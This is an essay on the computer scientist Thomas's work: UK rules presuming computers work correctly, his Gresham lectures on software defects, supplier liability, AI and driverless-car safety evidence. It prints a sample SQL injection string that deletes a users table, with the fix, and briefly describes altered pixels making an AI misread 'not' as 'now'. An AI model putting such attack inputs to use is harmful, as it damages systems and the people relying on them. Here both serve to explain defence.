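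The Ministry of Justice asked for suggestions in August 2020, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), a post by the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies (IALS) in London. Thomas was one of the nine authors who replied. In a paper also titled *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, Marshall, Christie and colleagues called the legal presumption that computers operate correctly unwarranted and the rules on disclosing computer records unsatisfactory. They wanted the party relying on a system to first disclose material such as its known faults and audit reports, then prove the system reliable if these raised doubts. Thomas also signed *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note by Bohm, Christie and colleagues (2022) on the injustice the rule had caused.

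The case for keeping some form of presumption is mainly practical. Computer evidence now appears in very many prosecutions, from fraud and rape to driving offences. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence, warned that section 69 would now cover text messages, emails and social media posts as well as accounting systems. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone and server was working, trials would take much longer and some guilty people would probably go free. Defendants can also rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it worked.

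Thomas and his co-authors didn't ask for full proof in every case, though this is a good argument against demanding it. The government itself suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as messages and photographs. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a response on which Thomas commented, questioned whether instruments should still get special treatment now that software controls most of them.

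The call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, but withdrew her amendment after the debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. When the Lords returned to the bill in March, Baroness Kidron called the government's approach a "quick fix" and asked how people harmed by a computer error could prove it without proper access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament. By then, the first appeal over Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks, was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

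The bill became law on 29 April. Two days later the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). It approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The changes left the presumption in place but were meant to make lawyers comply with existing conditions in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of these conditions requires proof that the information people fed into a machine was accurate, but such proof would not reveal a fault in the software that processed it.

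## The Gresham lectures on software and artificial intelligence

Sir Thomas Gresham, a Tudor merchant and financier, left money in his will for free public lectures in London. He chose the City of London Corporation and the Mercers' Company, one of the City's old trade guilds, to oversee the bequest. Both still oversaw it four centuries later, according to *A Brief History of Gresham College*. The college opened in 1597 with seven professors. It awards no degrees, and anyone can attend its lectures or watch them online.

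Gresham College had no professor of computing until a modern livery company, the Worshipful Company of Information Technologists, paid for one. Some accounts say Thomas took the post in 2014, and the college's profile of him gives 2014 in one line and 2015 in another. The later date is almost certainly right. In *Dr Victoria Baines appointed IT Livery Company Professor of IT*, the college's announcement of a later holder, both the college and the livery company say the post began in 2015.

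Thomas quoted his letter of application in his last lecture, *Computers and the Future* (2018). He had told the college that society depended on a software industry "still at the craft stage", in which most programmers lacked a basic understanding of computer science. He wanted to explain how this had happened and what it would take to turn the craft into a mature engineering profession. He added that the City's wealth depended on information technology.

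Thomas gave 19 lectures between 20 October 2015 and 12 June 2018. His topics included privacy, Bitcoin, online voting and cyberwar, but he kept returning to the poor quality of software and why its makers had so little reason to improve it.

### Defects and security holes

Thomas opened his first lecture, *Should We Trust Computers?* (2015), by saying that if every computer stopped, taps would run dry, trains would halt and there would be riots within hours. He then reviewed the evidence on software defects. Academic studies had found 10 to 30 defects per thousand lines of code. The American consultant Capers Jones had found about one per thousand in products from the most careful companies and over seven in products from others. Windows was said to have 50 million lines, so even at one defect per thousand it would contain 50,000. A typical new car had about 100 million lines.

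Thomas acknowledged that researchers differ in how they count defects and lines of code, so the figures are only roughly comparable. On Jones's scale, CDIS was about level with the most careful companies.

Thomas used iFACTS, the later air traffic system written in SPARK, to show that a large system could be much better. Its 250,000 lines of code produced more than 152,000 small statements to prove. Together, the proofs showed that the program could not fail while running because of an error such as dividing by zero. The SPARK tools proved 98.76 per cent of the statements automatically, and engineers helped with the remaining 1,900 or so. The whole job took three hours on a computer costing £2,000, and repeating it after a change took 15 minutes because the tools reused earlier proofs. This is good evidence against some programmers' claim that rigorous methods only work on small problems.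 However, the proofs he described were about crashes, and a program can show a controller the wrong information without crashing.

Thomas argued that most successful cyberattacks exploit ordinary bad engineering. One of his examples in *Cybersecurity* (2016) was an attack on a website that looks up users in a database. Slightly simplified, the website might build its request like this, putting whatever the visitor types in place of NAME:

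```
SELECT password FROM users WHERE username = 'NAME'
```

If the visitor types "Thomas", this works. But if an attacker types `'; DROP TABLE users; --`, the quotation mark ends the name and the semicolon ends the request, so the database treats the next few words as a new command and deletes its entire list of users. The two hyphens make it ignore anything after them. A programmer can prevent this by sending the name separately from the command, so that the database always treats it as text.

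Holes like this don't stop a program from working, so they can go unnoticed for years. In his first lecture, Thomas gave the example of a website's program that had already been running for more than two years when auditors checked its security. They found 16 security holes, but only one fault that affected how the program worked.

### Who should pay

Thomas thought suppliers kept selling insecure software because other people paid for the damage. He had made this argument before he went to Gresham, in a letter to the *Financial Times* that Hobbs reported in *Software manufacturers have little incentive to make products secure* (2015). He objected to campaigns telling people not to click on links in emails, because links are meant to be clicked. In the cybersecurity lecture, he compared software companies to lock makers. He argued that burglary is to be expected, so a lock that anyone can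 defeat is not fit for purpose, and its maker would soon go out of business. He wanted manufacturers to keep much of the liability for badly flawed software, though he didn't work out the legal details.

In economics, Gresham's law is the principle that bad money drives out good. Thomas proposed a "Gresham's Law of software", by which bad software drives out good because it is cheaper and quicker to write. Buyers can compare prices and features but can't easily see defects, so the company that reaches the market first usually wins.

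This seems to contradict another lesson in the same lecture, that rigorous development is cost-effective and can even be cheaper. Both can be true if careful software costs more up to release but less over the following years. A supplier only has a reason to care about those later costs if it has to pay them, as Praxis did because it had promised to repair CDIS free of charge. Liability would put other suppliers in a similar position, so Thomas's case for better engineering depends on liability more than he made clear.

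There is also a good case for releasing cheap software early and repairing it later. This approach gave people the web, free email and maps on their phones. If a photo app crashes, its user loses a few seconds restarting it. Most people would not pay more, or wait another year, for an app that had been proved correct. Strict liability could also deter small companies and volunteers who give their code away. Thomas accepted some of this. He called the industry brilliantly creative, and in *A Very Brief History of Computing, 1948-2015* (2016) he said that most software works well enough almost all of the time.

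The argument is weaker for software connected to a network, because the buyer isn't the only person at risk. In 2003 the Slammer worm used a fault in a common database product to infect more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It disrupted banks and transport, so people who had never bought the product suffered too. Repairing flaws later also depends on the maker finding them before criminals do. The number of flaws recorded each year has risen steeply since Thomas's lectures, especially in 2026. AI tools that search for flaws are a major reason, and attackers can use the same tools. Many of the flaws were there all along, so the rise doesn't mean that programmers have become worse, but it does support Thomas's claim that ordinary testing leaves a great many behind.

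Suppliers still disclaim responsibility. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist who gave a Gresham lecture on hospital computers with Thomas in 2018, points out in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that CrowdStrike's terms offered the software "as-is" and without any warranty. The law has begun to move towards Thomas's position. The US cybersecurity strategy aims to shift liability to software makers, according to the business site smb.london. An EU directive covering products sold after 9 December 2026 makes manufacturers liable for defective software that injures people or damages their property. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help an airline grounded by a similar failure.

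### The lecture on artificial intelligence

Thomas gave the lecture *Artificial Intelligence* on 13 June 2017. He began with Alan Turing, who asked in 1950 whether machines could think, and he largely took Turing's side. If a machine answers questions as well as a person does, he suggested, we may have to say, for consistency, that it understands them, since we have no better evidence that other people do. He was less impressed by the AI of the day. Programs had beaten the best players at chess and Go, but each worked only in a narrow area.

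Most of his concerns were about machine learning, which means building a system by adjusting it to data instead of writing out its rules. The commonest kind is the neural network, a large collection of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results together with another number called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

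Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on the examples. An engineer can check a conventional program piece by piece because each piece has a stated purpose, but a single weight among millions has none. Developers often have no full specification either, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. They can try the network on pictures it hasn't seen before, but they are then relying on testing again.

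Turing had predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Thomas said that the problem was still unsolved, and listed open research questions from a Royal Society report published that April. The questions were how to verify machine learning systems more accurately, how to get explanations that people can understand, how to deal with bias in data, and how to protect the systems from attack.

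Bias worried him partly because the systems' decisions came without explanations. A system trained on human language learns the prejudices in it, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay had begun posting racist messages on Twitter. A system that makes decisions about people might use criteria that would be unlawful if a human used them, and people might be unable to tell. He also noted that only 3 per cent of people in the Royal Society's survey felt they knew even a fair amount about machine learning, which left a lot of power with experts and companies. He expected businesses to use these systems long before anyone could show that they were safe, secure or free from unacceptable discrimination.

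Thomas then turned to the "singularity", the point at which machines more intelligent than people design still more intelligent ones. He saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't match a brain. He said there was no good evidence for the argument that brains depend on quantum effects that silicon can't copy, and that if it were true, an artificial machine might be able to use the same effects. He quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and others that AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but also gave the view of Alan Bundy, an AI researcher, that such machines were very far off. Thomas didn't choose between them, and said it was not yet clear whether AI would bring extraordinary progress or this would be "our final century".

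A year later, in his last lecture, he was more definite about the timing. He said that the singularity "will happen but not soon", and that an AI would one day be able to do everything a human can, "but not in my lifetime". He still didn't say whether the warnings were right.

He also said in 2018 that generally applicable AI seemed "as far in the future as ever", which now looks wrong. By 2026 a single AI system can write large programs, prove new theorems and answer hard questions in most academic subjects. It can't yet do everything a person can, so the prediction about his lifetime may still come true, but that seems much less likely than it did. He was right that AI would disrupt work more than most people then expected.

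### Driverless cars and the limits of road testing

In his October 2017 lecture *Is Society Ready for Driverless cars?*, Thomas applied the same questions to cars. At Level 5, the highest level of automation, a car can drive itself on any road in any conditions. The British government expected driverless cars to arrive between 2022 and 2027. Thomas thought it would take at least a decade, and perhaps far longer, to build Level 5 cars and show that they were as safe as human drivers. Google's test cars had handed control back to a human 341 times in 424,331 miles, or about once every 1,200 miles, though the rate was improving.

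Some of his doubts were about how people would behave. Pedestrians who know that a driverless car will always stop have no reason to wait at a crossing, and human drivers could learn to force it to give way. In cars that still need a driver's help, people would stop paying attention and then have to take over in an emergency. He predicted that drivers would get the blame for some accidents caused by the software or the design.

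He mainly asked how anyone could show that such a car was safe. He suggested requiring enough evidence to be 99 per cent confident that a new model was at least as safe as an average human driver. Collecting that evidence through road testing takes a very long time.

Suppose a fleet averages one fatal crash per 100 million miles (the example is not Thomas's). The chance that it drives d million miles without one is e^(−d/100), which falls to 5 per cent when d is about 300. So to rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence, the fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If it has one, the distance rises to about 474 million. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a similar calculation by RAND, an American research organisation, which came to 275 million miles for a slightly higher death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles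 an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016).

Thomas quoted the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, which concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone. His own standard would be even harder to meet. He used a British figure of 1.8 deaths per billion miles, which at 99 per cent confidence requires about 2.6 billion miles without a death. However, the British figure seems to cover only people travelling in cars. Including pedestrians and cyclists killed by cars would raise the human death rate and shorten the required distance. Thomas also pointed out that driverless cars would need frequent software updates, which could invalidate all the earlier testing.

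A fleet could show that it matched the human rate for injury accidents much sooner than for fatal ones. Thomas's figures for Britain in 2015 include 140,056 accidents in which someone was hurt, of which 1,616 were fatal. Injury accidents were therefore about 87 times as common, so the fleet would need to drive about an eighty-seventh of the distance.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a four-lane road in Arizona with her bicycle (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022). The car's safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not Uber, much as Thomas had predicted. After the crash he asked other engineers, in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018), whether anyone had defined the evidence that a Level 5 car should need for a licence.

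The industry then took an approach that Thomas had largely dismissed. He had said it wouldn't be practical to keep driverless cars off particular roads or out of bad weather, and that any car below Level 5 would need a human driver on board. In December 2020 Waymo, Google's sister company, began offering the public taxi rides with no driver in part of Phoenix, according to *Self-driving car*. A taxi company can choose where and when its cars run, so it has a much smaller problem to solve.

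By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a driver. The company reported roughly 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than it would expect from human drivers in the same places. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The distance was too short to show whether the cars were also in fewer fatal crashes, and the software had changed many times. So Thomas was right that companies would put these cars into service before proving them safe. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped its San Francisco service in 2023 after a series of injuries to pedestrians. But if Waymo's results are even roughly correct, people would also have been injured while companies waited for the proof Thomas wanted.

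### Evidence for AI systems

Thomas's later comments on AI have been brief. In June 2023 Les Chambers, an engineer, argued on a mailing list for safety specialists that neural networks were replacing code, so familiar protections such as code reviews would disappear. He proposed training a "moral AI" to judge the others. Thomas replied in *AI and the virtuous test Oracle* (2023) that people who create risks should have to control them and provide evidence that they have done so. "AI doesn't change that," he wrote. His September message, *Useful article on AI and safety by John McDermid* (2023), contained only a link to the article by McDermid, a safety researcher. Thomas doesn't mention the singularity or human-level AI in either post, so they don't show whether he has changed his mind about them.

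His principle doesn't explain how to get the evidence. In the same discussion, Bertrand Ricque, who worked on safety standards at the French company Safran, said that the best machine learning he had seen in cars made roughly three errors in every thousand cases. He wanted an error rate between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million before discussing whether to accept it. In August of that year, Chambers (2023) was still asking where the standards explained how to engineer such a system safely.

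The problem remained in July 2026, when Desmond Higham described in a Royal Society post changing the pixels in a picture of the handwritten words "a robot may not injure a human being". People saw no difference, but an AI system read "not" as "now". He wrote that all AI classifiers seem vulnerable to this kind of trick. Machine learning is still far from matching the safety of aviation. At the accident rate for commercial jets in 2022, a person could take one flight a day for about 25,000 years before expecting a fatal accident, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

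The prospects are much better when an AI writes an ordinary program that engineers can check before anyone uses it. Higham also reports mathematicians' concern that AI can produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. A proof-checking program can largely deal with this because it checks every step, whoever wrote the proof. AI systems now write long proofs that such programs accept. If they can also write them for everyday software, they will remove much of the labour that made Praxis's methods expensive. Engineers will still have to find out what the customer needs, as Praxis did when it questioned NATS about CDIS.
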